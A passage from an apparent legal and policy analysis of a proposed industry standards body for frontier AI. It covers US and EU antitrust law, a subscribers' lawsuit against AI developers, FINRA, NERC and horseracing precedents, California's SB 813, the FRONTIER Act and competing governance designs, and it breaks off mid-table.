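Congress reduced this risk with the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, which extended an older law on joint research ventures. An organisation qualifies if it develops voluntary consensus standards through procedures that provide openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. The Act takes these requirements from a 1998 White House circular. Congress wrote in the Act's findings that no single group of interested persons should dominate, but neither document sets a numerical limit like ANSI's one-third.

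Courts must judge a qualifying body's standards work under the rule of reason. The Act covers interpreting a standard, the activity for which ASME was held liable, and using one for certification. A body can limit the damages it faces by notifying the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of starting work on a standard. A successful plaintiff can then recover only its actual losses, plus interest and legal costs, instead of three times its losses.

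The companies that take part get much less protection. The Act excludes them from its definition of a standards body and preserves full liability for those whose business would benefit directly. Suppose SAFA's founders conspired to set an unjustified threshold that cost Cohere $50 million. If SAFA qualified and had given notice, it would owe $50 million plus interest and costs, but the founders could still face $150 million in damages.

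A SAFA whose three founders wrote the standards alone would probably not qualify for the Act's protection, because it would lack balance. Following ANSI's procedures would be the simplest remedy, though they can take months. The Act also does not protect agreements that fix prices or divide markets, or needless exchanges of information about costs and sales. A promise to slow development would be hard to describe as a consensus standard.

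### The European Commission's guidelines

SAFA's standards would affect models sold in Europe, where competition law applies even to bodies based abroad. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors say that a standardisation agreement will normally not restrict competition if it meets four conditions:

- All competitors in the affected markets can take part.
- The procedure for adopting the standard is transparent.
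- Nobody has to comply with the standard.
- Everyone can get access to it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

The American law mainly concerns how a body reaches decisions, while the European guidelines also cover what a company must do afterwards. A shared test method could meet all four conditions. A binding release condition would fail the third, but it would not automatically be illegal. The Commission would examine its effects on the market and could accept it if the benefits outweighed the harm and consumers got a fair share of those benefits.

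The guidelines let a new body start with a small group to make quick progress, as long as other competitors can get involved at the major milestones. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore write a first draft themselves, but they would be unwise to adopt it before Meta, Cohere and others had a real chance to change it.

In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler, in technical meetings, not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although the technology existed. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission did not object to the companies' discussions of a standard filler neck for the tanks that hold the cleaning fluid.

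### The debate over a waiver

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that frontier developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on development. He wrote that the US government did not need to take part in the talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. AI companies may have sought more than a narrow waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

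OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that his company, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver to discuss safety. He and Amodei could both be right. Lehane was describing existing talks, which appeared to concern safety rather than slower development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Amodei also wanted to coordinate the pace of development, which existing law is much less likely to allow.

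Antitrust officials were mostly unsympathetic. Ferguson, the FTC chairman who spoke of "moat digging", said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving a personal opinion. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

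These assurances are hard to rely on without written guidance. The Justice Department and FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. The agencies were working on a new version in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The old guidelines would not have helped SAFA's founders much, because the general safety zone covered only collaborations with no more than 20% of the market.

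A 2014 statement by the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission says that companies can normally share technical information about cyber threats. SAFA could extend this practice to methods for tricking a model into giving dangerous answers, but Mondaq cautions that the statement may not settle questions about pace, capabilities or release dates.

The founders could also send SAFA's draft rules to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter does not bind private plaintiffs, and a later administration may read it differently. IEEE received a favourable letter on its patent policy in 2015. In 2020 the department issued a supplement to that letter, in which it said that people had misread the original.

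Only Congress can provide a firmer exemption. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed to let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Their proposal had reportedly become part of the annual defence bill by mid-September. As described, it would help SAFA run an incident-reporting system but would not protect an agreement on release conditions or a slowdown.

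### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Google in federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Their complaint alleges that the companies made an illegal agreement when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposal on the day he published it. It also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

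The plaintiffs argue that competitors cannot jointly decide that competition is too dangerous, which is close to what the Supreme Court held in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

Proving an agreement will be harder. Praising a rival's essay does not commit a company to following it, and the complaint must allege facts that make a real commitment plausible. Altman also emphasised in his response that OpenAI could begin its own safety work without waiting for an exemption. If OpenAI or Anthropic paused training after a security incident, either could say it had reasons to do so regardless of what its competitors did.

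The subscribers must also show that a slowdown harmed them. In a separate case, a judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that they would otherwise have had better search engines. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), published on 8 November, describes both cases and mentions no ruling on the subscribers' claims.

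SAFA's votes and minutes would make it easier for future plaintiffs to prove what the companies agreed, so a dispute over a release condition would centre on the condition's effects. The minutes would also help the founders if they showed a technical reason for each threshold and no discussion of launch plans.

### What the White House Accord protects

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's line on meeting to "establish standards and best practices". That line gives the companies no antitrust immunity, because a president cannot suspend the Sherman Act by signing a statement.

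Oil companies that bought up surplus petrol in the 1930s to raise prices tried a similar defence, saying that federal officials had known about it. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940) that officials' knowledge or tacit approval gave the companies no immunity, because they had not followed the procedure Congress had set for obtaining it.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act provides a comparable procedure today. It gives companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that serve national defence, if the government sponsors the agreements and follows detailed rules on approval and monitoring. The Accord does not set up such a process. The Justice Department may hesitate to sue over meetings that the president encouraged, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

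## What changes when government supervises a private body

SAFA's founders reportedly plan to have no government supervisor, though FINRA, their reported model, has one. Compared with FINRA, a voluntary body such as the Frontier Model Forum lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight, according to an article in Lawfare.

### FINRA's structure

FINRA is a Delaware non-profit corporation with more than 3,000 member firms. Its power over them comes from the federal Securities Exchange Act, not from Delaware law. The Act requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one open to ordinary brokers.

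FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). The board appoints the public governors, who may not have a material business relationship with a member firm. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from medium-sized firms and three from large ones. No firm is guaranteed a seat, so a large bank that wants one has to win its competitors' votes. Elections would restrain SAFA's founders much less, because three companies electing three directors would probably get one each.

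FINRA's members pay fees based on their revenue, number of registered staff and trading. FINRA keeps the money from fines out of its ordinary budget and ignores it when setting staff pay, which reduces the temptation to fine firms for income. It imposed its largest penalty in 2021, ordering the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, including compensation to customers.

### How a FINRA rule takes effect

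The rule that lets FINRA label high-risk firms "restricted" took 32 months to go from a public draft to a binding requirement:

1. In May 2019 FINRA published a draft and asked for comments.
2. After its board had authorised a revised version, FINRA filed it with the SEC in November 2020.
3. The SEC published the proposal in December and invited more comments. It had to approve the rule if it found it consistent with the Securities Exchange Act. The law gave it at most 240 days, after which the rule would have counted as approved.
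4. The SEC approved the rule on 30 July 2021, just before that deadline.
5. The rule took effect in January 2022.

A developer that releases a model every four months would release two during a full SEC review and eight during the whole 32 months. Some FINRA rule changes, such as changes to its fees, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. An AI law could treat changes to capability thresholds the same way.

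Even after approval, the SEC can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of any self-regulatory organisation it supervises, as Thomas notes. It rarely does so, but the possibility gives FINRA a reason to act before the SEC does.

### How a FINRA disciplinary case proceeds

Suppose FINRA's examiners suspect that a firm has overcharged its customers.

1. FINRA's staff demand records and testimony. A firm that refuses can lose its membership for that alone.
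2. If the staff find a violation, the firm usually settles. If it contests the charges, FINRA files a formal complaint.
3. A FINRA hearing officer and two people with industry experience hear the case.
4. Either side has 25 days to appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, most of whose members come from outside the industry.
5. If the firm loses again, it has 30 days to ask the SEC for a review. The SEC can uphold, reduce or cancel the penalty but cannot increase it.
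6. The firm can challenge the SEC's decision in a federal appeals court.

An application to the SEC automatically suspends a fine but not an expulsion. An expelled firm therefore has to stop trading while it waits for the SEC's decision, unless the SEC agrees to delay the expulsion.

### Which powers SAFA would keep

FINRA's fines work mainly because firms need to stay members, so a firm that has already left the business has little reason to pay. FINRA's predecessor expelled a small firm, Fiero Brothers, and fined it and its owner $1 million. They didn't pay, and in 2011 a federal appeals court held that FINRA had no authority to sue for the money.

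OpenAI could leave SAFA and continue selling its models the next day. Without compulsory membership and federal supervision, SAFA's powers would compare with FINRA's as follows:

| Power | FINRA | SAFA as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Write binding rules | Yes, with SEC approval | Only for companies that agree to them |
| Demand records | Yes, and refusal can end a firm's business | Only under a contract |
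| Fine a company | Yes | Only under a contract |
| Expel a company | Yes, which keeps it out of most of the securities business | Yes, but the company can still sell its models |
| Test a product and publish the result | Federal law does not give it this job | Yes, if the developer hands over the model and agrees to publication |
| Avoid damages claims over its decisions | Courts give it broad immunity | No such immunity |

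SAFA could make its fines easier to collect by holding a deposit from each member. If every founder deposited $20 million, SAFA could deduct a fine from the deposit instead of suing for it, though the founder might sue to recover the money. SAFA could also withdraw its certificate from a model and publish the reasons.

To increase the pressure on developers before Congress acts, Thomas suggests that the president sponsor a voluntary agreement among them under the Defense Production Act. CAISI would approve the resulting test guidelines, and federal agencies would buy AI only from developers that followed them. This would give SAFA's standards some force, but only over companies that want government contracts, and a later president could cancel the policy.

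### The constitutional limit

Congress can't give FINRA's powers to SAFA without government supervision. In 1935 Congress let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal, together with a majority of miners, set working hours for the whole industry. The Supreme Court struck this down the next year in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* because it let private companies regulate their competitors. In 1940 the Court upheld a revised scheme in which coal producers proposed prices and a government commission could approve, change or reject them.

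Lawyers call this limit the private nondelegation doctrine. When a statute gives a private body a regulatory role, the doctrine generally requires a government body to supervise it, as the National Law Review's *Alpine v. FINRA Big News* (2024) explains.

Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, used the doctrine to challenge FINRA. FINRA had sanctioned Alpine in 2022 and ordered it to stop certain practices. FINRA's staff later accused the firm of ignoring the order and began an expedited proceeding to expel it. According to Securities Lawyer 101's *Court of Appeals Partially Rules in Favor of Alpine Securities* (2024), the trial court refused to intervene, reasoning that the SEC can review all of FINRA's decisions.

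On 22 November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held by two votes to one that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Otherwise, expulsion would drive Alpine out of the securities industry before a win at the SEC could help it (Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024)). But the court allowed the expedited proceeding to continue and did not decide whether FINRA's structure as a whole is constitutional.

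Alpine asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, but the Court declined in June 2025, and the broader challenge went back to the trial court. A 2026 essay by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, still relied on the appeals court's preliminary ruling.

A supervised AI body could probably satisfy the court by suspending any expulsion or ban until an agency had reviewed it. But the review could take months, during which the developer could keep selling a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. To prevent that, Congress would have to let the agency itself order a temporary hold on the model within days.

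The Constitution requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint federal officers. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, makes the more far-reaching objection that FINRA enforces federal law without any officers appointed this way, and that a similar body for AI would have the same defect.

If the courts agreed, FINRA's model would lose much of its appeal. Thomas argues that a private board is the best protection against political interference because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. A board appointed by the president would offer much less protection.

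### The horseracing cases

Congress tried the FINRA model again in 2020, when it authorised the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private non-profit, to write and enforce rules on doping and racetrack safety. The FTC supervises the Authority. Racehorse owners and several states sued.

In 2022 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled that the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority's rulemaking power was unconstitutional because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could only accept or reject the Authority's rules. Congress amended the law within weeks to let the FTC change them, as the Securities and Exchange Commission can change the rules of FINRA, the private body that oversees brokerage firms.

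The amendment settled the dispute over the Authority's power to write rules, but courts still disagreed about its power to enforce them. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that the Authority still had too much freedom to investigate and penalise people before the FTC became involved. The Sixth Circuit had already upheld the same law, and the Eighth Circuit soon did too, partly because the FTC could review penalties afresh and make rules limiting the Authority's enforcement.

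In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the Fifth and Eighth Circuits' decisions and told both courts to reconsider them in light of its recent ruling on a telephone subsidy programme. That ruling had allowed a private company to help run the programme because a federal commission kept the final say. The order did not affect the Sixth Circuit's decision in favour of the Authority or resolve the disagreement over enforcement. In 2026 the Cato Institute still cited the litigation as a warning to anyone planning an AI FINRA.

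An AI law is more likely to survive a constitutional challenge if it lets the supervising agency edit standards and review penalties before they take effect. SAFA as planned would avoid the constitutional problem because it would have no public power. The problem would arise if Congress required developers to get SAFA's certificate.

### Electricity standards before and after federal approval

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, wrote voluntary standards for power companies for decades. On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power after a series of failures that began in Ohio. Investigators found that companies had violated several of NERC's standards, but NERC could not punish them for it.

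In 2005 Congress authorised binding standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) chose NERC to write them. FERC approved 83 of NERC's standards in March 2007, and they became enforceable that June. The standards bind power companies whether or not they join NERC. Congress could likewise make a SAFA standard binding on Meta without forcing Meta to join its competitors' association.

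Power companies, large customers and other interested groups vote on each draft standard. NERC's independent trustees then adopt it, and FERC can approve it or send it back. FERC can't rewrite a standard but can order one on a specific subject. After gunmen damaged an electrical substation in California in 2013, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard on physical security. NERC met the deadline. FERC approved the standard eight months after its order, but told NERC to remove or fix an ambiguous word that could have left some important sites unprotected.

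Thomas thinks FERC's power to order a standard is too weak, because FERC can't impose consequences if NERC's response is inadequate. He would let a government agency supervising AI standards request a rule by a fixed date and write its own if the industry failed to produce a good one.

NERC has to file each penalty with FERC at least 31 days before it takes effect, which gives FERC a chance to stop it. The SEC did not have that chance before a FINRA expulsion took effect.

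### California's independent verifiers

California is trying another kind of supervision, in which the state approves the people who check AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 on 9 September 2026. It instructs the state's Government Operations Agency to designate "independent verification organisations" and to publish the criteria by 1 January 2028. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

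The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets companies, non-profits, universities and individuals apply if they audit AI for others. Applicants must show they have the expertise to assess risk and must disclose the methods they plan to use. The agency can develop grounds for suspending them, such as misleading statements, poor records or weak cybersecurity.

A verifier may take money from the company it assesses, but only at market rates, and the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether the verifier is free of the company's control and can run its operations and management without relying on the company. A SAFA run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have trouble meeting this condition when it assessed any of the three. Developers can still choose their own verifiers, as the factories in Gujarat chose their auditors.

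SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. Failing to follow such a standard doesn't create liability by itself.

SAFA could benefit from the law without becoming a verifier. The agency has to consider standards from private organisations, so it could adopt one of SAFA's. An audit against that standard would then count as evidence in a California court, even if another organisation carried it out.

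An earlier version of SB 813, described in a California State Assembly document, would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. The final law relies more on existing standards.

On 18 November Newsom released recommendations from a group of experts that would have the state, instead of the companies themselves, set baseline standards for all AI companies, Random Length News reports. Under the recommendations, companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and limit the use of AI to design its successors.

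SAFA's standards would then add to the state's baseline or serve as drafts for the state to consider. But most of these recommendations would need new legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. Its strictest rules would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter that draws on the bill's text. SAFA's three founders probably exceed both figures.

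Each of these companies would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether the company's safety framework, if followed, would keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. This review goes further than the procedural audits in Google's plan. Smaller companies that the bill still classes as large developers would need only annual audits of whether they follow their frameworks.

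Fathom (2026), a non-profit that also proposed SB 813, supports the federal bill because several verifiers could compete and the government could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. The threat of losing a licence would at least partly offset verifiers' incentive to please their customers. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to study the verifier market every year.

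OpenAI supports third-party audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government itself to review the most advanced models.

If the bill passed, Commerce would take over qualifying auditors, one of SAFA's planned jobs, at least for the largest developers. SAFA could still write test methods for the licensed verifiers to use. The bill would also replace some state laws on frontier safety, including California's, though its effect on SB 813, which Newsom signed later, is less clear.

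In mid-September the FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the House might vote in December on a package that included it. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

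### Lessons from financial crises

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, accepts that a self-regulatory organisation could have a narrow role in governing AI. But in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), an essay for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, he argues that such bodies cannot replace public oversight. He also worries about rules that benefit a few established companies at the public's expense.

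The 2008 financial crisis supports his view of voluntary supervision. From 2004 the SEC supervised five large investment banks under a voluntary programme. By the end of September 2008, one had gone bankrupt, two had agreed to sell themselves to commercial banks (one in an emergency), and two had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The SEC's chairman shut the programme down and concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work". Kahn reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio raised a similar concern about Hassabis's plan and asked for a clear timetable for making it mandatory.

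Compulsory membership does not prevent every failure. Allen Stanford fraudulently sold about $7 billion of certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua, many of them through a FINRA member firm. FINRA's own 2009 review found that its staff had received credible warnings years earlier but had doubted that the certificates were securities and therefore within FINRA's authority. An AI body could make the same mistake with a dangerous system that falls just outside its definition of a frontier model.

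Public regulators also miss things. The SEC received detailed warnings about Bernard Madoff for years and examined his business several times without discovering the fraud. Supervising a private body helps only if the supervisor has enough expertise to question the body's work. CAISI would need many more staff to do this, whichever private body it oversaw.

The best case for relying on industry expertise is nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose experts inspect one another's plants. *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), written by a member of the institute's advisory board, credits the institute's success to keeping learning separate from punishment. Engineers can discuss mistakes more openly with colleagues who will not fine them.

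But the institute worked alongside a regulator that could close a plant. In the 1980s the institute repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but the plant's owner did not fix the problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then pressed the company's directors to replace its management, and the top executives soon left.

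Some critics would skip the private regulator. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls for a new expert agency to enforce safety testing, competition and data protection. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argues in *Slippery slop* that officials should also use existing laws. She points out that AI companies can already be sued over negligence and defective products.

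Thomas replies that Congress could in theory give an agency all the advantages of a private body, but has never done so. For example, it doesn't let civil servants earn the $1 million a year that he estimates a top AI engineer costs. His argument is stronger for testing than for punishment, since deciding whether to fine a company requires fewer AI engineers than finding out what its model can do.

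The Cato Institute would divide the work in much the same way. Private bodies would write standards, test models and audit developers, while a public agency would decide whether to punish a company or keep its model off the market. Cato also warns that supervision tends to grow. In 1934 Congress gave stock exchanges wide freedom to govern themselves, but in 1975 it greatly expanded the SEC's control after experience had revealed gaps in self-regulation. A supervised SAFA could therefore become slower and more like a government agency over time.

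Steele's objection applies more strongly to SAFA than to FINRA. FINRA supplements federal securities laws that the SEC and the courts can enforce without it. The federal government has no comparable safety law for frontier AI, so if SAFA's members agreed on a weak standard, no federal regulator would have a stronger one to enforce.

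## Proposed structures tested against the same events

Without a federal safety law, a frontier AI standards body would depend heavily on its own rules. Several designs for such a body have appeared since July 2026. They differ mainly in whether they focus on protecting its independence from a hostile White House, the developers' money, or control by one country.

### Boards that the president cannot dismiss

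The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* gave the president power over almost any agency that might supervise an AI body, so Thomas focuses on protecting the private board. Only the board could remove a member, and members would serve staggered terms of more than four years.

Developers would elect the industry members, and independent members would outnumber them by two or three. A candidate for an independent seat would need majority support from both the industry members and the sitting independents. The supervising agency could veto the choice.

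Developers could exploit this double vote. Suppose the board has 12 independent and 10 industry members, as FINRA's does. Five industry members could deny every candidate a majority of the ten. Once three independents had left, industry members would outnumber independents ten to nine. To prevent this, the law would have to let departing independents stay until someone replaces them.

Thomas would also let the supervising agency, not the body, decide which developers must join, because existing members would be tempted to choose criteria that favor themselves. The rules would cover models that a developer uses only internally. The money would come from a levy on companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. If those customers spent $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.06% would raise $60 million. Google both supplies computing power and builds models,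 so the levy would dilute its influence less than OpenAI's.

Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley law professor, would rather avoid a regulator that answers to the White House. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, he argues that developers already have many of the procedures they need. Microsoft, for example, has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI since 2019 and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But nobody independent checks that companies follow their own procedures. Gadinis would add a written standard and a corps of auditors to verify compliance with it.

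Gadinis takes accounting as his model. Its international standards came from a club of professional bodies until 2001, and he recounts that the club changed after the SEC made this a condition of recognising its rules. This complicates his argument, because the standard-setters became independent under pressure from a government agency, and SAFA's founders face no similar pressure.

### Keeping developers' money out of the standards

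Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, would divide the work among separate organisations with separate funding:

- **Specifications** define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only money from outside the AI industry would pay for them.
- **Infrastructure** means the shared tools that make different evaluators' results comparable. Developers would pay for it through an engineering body such as MLCommons.
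- **Evaluation** would go to institutions with a record of serving the public. The essay suggests pairing a defence research organisation such as RAND with a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

Evaluators now get access to a model only if its developer agrees, and they need that agreement for each release. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore cover several years of funding and model access, including access to unreleased models, in one agreement, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either. They would also certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single test result, since models change between tests.

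The essay doesn't name a source for the non-industry money. Writing specifications costs much less than testing models, so a modest public grant or a few charities could probably pay for it. But Congress can cut a grant, and critics may object to a charity's ties to AI companies, as they did with METR.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

An American body could satisfy all these conditions and still have little authority in Brussels or Beijing. In *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, Trager (2026), who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, proposed an international standards body that would work as follows:

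1. Governments create the body through a declaration at a summit or a meeting of ministers, without a treaty.
2. Its members agree on standards, such as compulsory safety evaluations by third parties.
3. Each country writes the standards into its own law. The body checks those laws and certifies the countries that comply.
4. Members can refuse to buy AI from countries that fail, or to sell them chips and cloud computing.

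Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) had already proposed certifying jurisdictions, drawing on the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. The money laundering body, the Financial Action Task Force, began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 declaration. Trager says it has grown from 16 members to 40 and that about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, largely because banks avoid countries on its blacklist. He thinks an AI version could start within months. In September, according to Stan, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI.

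The trade restrictions would be hard to use against the United States. It has no federal safety law for frontier AI, so it could fail its first assessment, but few members would want to give up American models and chips. Trager expects the United States and China to join, especially if their trading partners do. A country could also pass a good law and not enforce it, so he suggests monitoring enforcement with data from the companies that supply computing power. Countries would still need technical standards to write into their laws, and SAFA could supply them.

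### Four candidate structures

The published designs leave out many of the clauses that would settle a dispute, so the candidates in this table use invented but realistic terms in their place. In each one, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are the founders and split the cost of $60 million a year equally. The association and the company are based in Delaware, the foundation is Swiss, and the hosted project uses terms like those of the Joint Development Foundation.

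| Clause | Developers' association | Independent foundation | Founders' company | Hosted project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | One director per member | Nine trustees without ties to developers, who choose their successors with an outside panel's approval | One manager per owner | One representative per steering member |
| Adopting or changing a standard | Two-thirds of directors | Six of nine experts on a separate technical board | All managers | Three-quarters of steering members |
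| Payment | Annual dues | Contracts with three years' notice | Annual payments, with loss of the owner's share if it misses one | Annual fees, which the host holds |
| Owner of the standards | The association | The foundation | The company | The project's own compartment in the host's LLC |
| Sale | Two-thirds of members can sell the standards | The deed forbids a sale | Owners can sell if all of them agree | No shares, and any transfer must fit the host's purpose |
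| Entry | Two-thirds of members must agree | No members, and equal terms for all developers | All owners must agree | Three-quarters of steering members must agree to a new steering seat |
| Public supervision | Two-thirds of members can accept it | The trustees can accept it | All owners must agree | The host must change its standard charter |

### A founder stops paying

If a founder withholds its $20 million, the payment clause determines how soon the body loses the money. A member of the association can resign when its dues come up for renewal. It then loses its vote, and the other two founders must pay $30 million each or cut the budget by a third. Each remaining founder also gains a veto over every standard, because a two-thirds vote of two directors requires both.

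The hosted project would have a similar gap. At the host's rates, the fee it charges the project would fall by $1.2 million, so the project would lose $18.8 million.

In the company, the two other owners can pay $10 million each and take over the missing founder's share, leaving them with half the company each. Delaware law lets an LLC agreement impose a penalty this harsh. The penalty works only if the founder still values its share, so it would do little to deter a founder that has stopped caring about the standards.

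The foundation has the most time, because the departing founder still owes it three years of payments. After that, it needs new funding or a smaller budget.

### The founders want a weaker standard

Suppose a founder plans to release a model next month, but the model exceeds the standard's limit on cyberattack skills. Under the association's adoption clause, the founder needs only one other director's agreement to raise the limit. The two could raise it the same day unless the bylaws required a comment period.

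In both the company and the hosted project, weakening the limit requires all three founders' votes. A founder whose own model passes has a commercial reason to refuse, because the limit is holding back a rival. No founder has that reason if all three have models that would fail, which is also when a weaker limit would let the most dangerous models onto the market.

In the foundation, the founders would have to persuade six of nine experts who don't work for them. The founders have more influence at the start, because they choose the first trustees, who appoint the first experts. The outside panel should therefore approve the first trustees as well as their successors.

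Any of the four structures could include a clause that delays a weaker limit until six months after the vote but applies a stricter one immediately. This would prevent a founder from relaxing a limit for a model that was about to launch. The drawback is that a limit set too low by mistake would hold back harmless models for six months. Under all four structures, a founder could still release the model without a certificate.

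### An outsider offers $500 million

Two of the association's three members could vote to sell the standards. They could then close the association and share the money if its dissolution clause allowed it.

The company's owners would receive about $167 million each. Their consent clause stops one founder from selling its share to a buyer the others oppose, but it does not protect the public if all three want to sell.

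A buyer would find little to acquire in the hosted project, but it could ask for a steering seat, which would give it a vote on the standards for the price of the annual fee. The foundation's deed would require the trustees to refuse a sale, and only a Swiss public authority could change the deed. The clause that blocks a sale would also block a sensible transfer to a better-run non-profit, so the deed should allow such a transfer with the authority's approval.

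### Another developer wants to join

李 reports concern that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and make it hard for some competitors, especially developers of open models, to help write standards. The entry clauses differ most in how much power the founders would lose by admitting a fourth developer.

In the association, two founders can admit the newcomer over the third's objection. Each of the four members would then pay $15 million. Two-thirds of four directors rounds up to three, so the three founders could still outvote the newcomer if they voted together.

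The founders have a stronger reason to refuse the newcomer a steering seat in the hosted project, because under the three-quarters rule a fourth steering member would end each founder's veto. They might prefer to offer the newcomer a cheaper class of membership with no steering vote.

In the company, every owner keeps its veto no matter how many others join. But a fourth owner would make agreement harder, and any founder can block its entry or demand a high price for it. The foundation has no members. A new developer gets the drafts, the right to comment and the certificate on the same terms as the founders, who have no vote.

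### The government offers to make the standards binding

Under any of these structures, a federal agency can write a private standard into a regulation, but it adopts one particular edition. If the body later weakened or tightened the standard, the old edition would remain binding until the agency adopted the new one.

A 1996 law requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards where practical. The association and the company would struggle to meet the usual conditions of openness and balance, because only their founders vote. An agency could still use their standards, but doing so would invite the complaint that three companies had written the law for their competitors.

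If the government wanted continuing control, it would need at least the power to approve each new standard. The supervision clause determines who can agree to that. Two members can accept government approval on the association's behalf, but any such arrangement for the company can be refused by a single owner. The hosted project couldn't add a public supervisor to its charter on its own, because the host uses the same legal terms for all its projects.

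The foundation most closely resembles an existing arrangement. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* explains that the SEC recognises FASB's accounting standards as "generally accepted" and oversees the structure. But Congress may be reluctant to give that status to a body under Swiss supervision. The founders could avoid this problem by using a Delaware non-profit with no voting members, although its trustees might then be able to repeal the ban on a sale.

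Making a standard binding would also weaken its owner's control over the text. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., let a non-profit post private standards that had been incorporated into regulations online for free. A body that relied on selling copies could lose income.

### Outcomes of the five events

| Event | Deciding clause | Association | Foundation | Company | Hosted project |
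|---|---|---|---|---|---|
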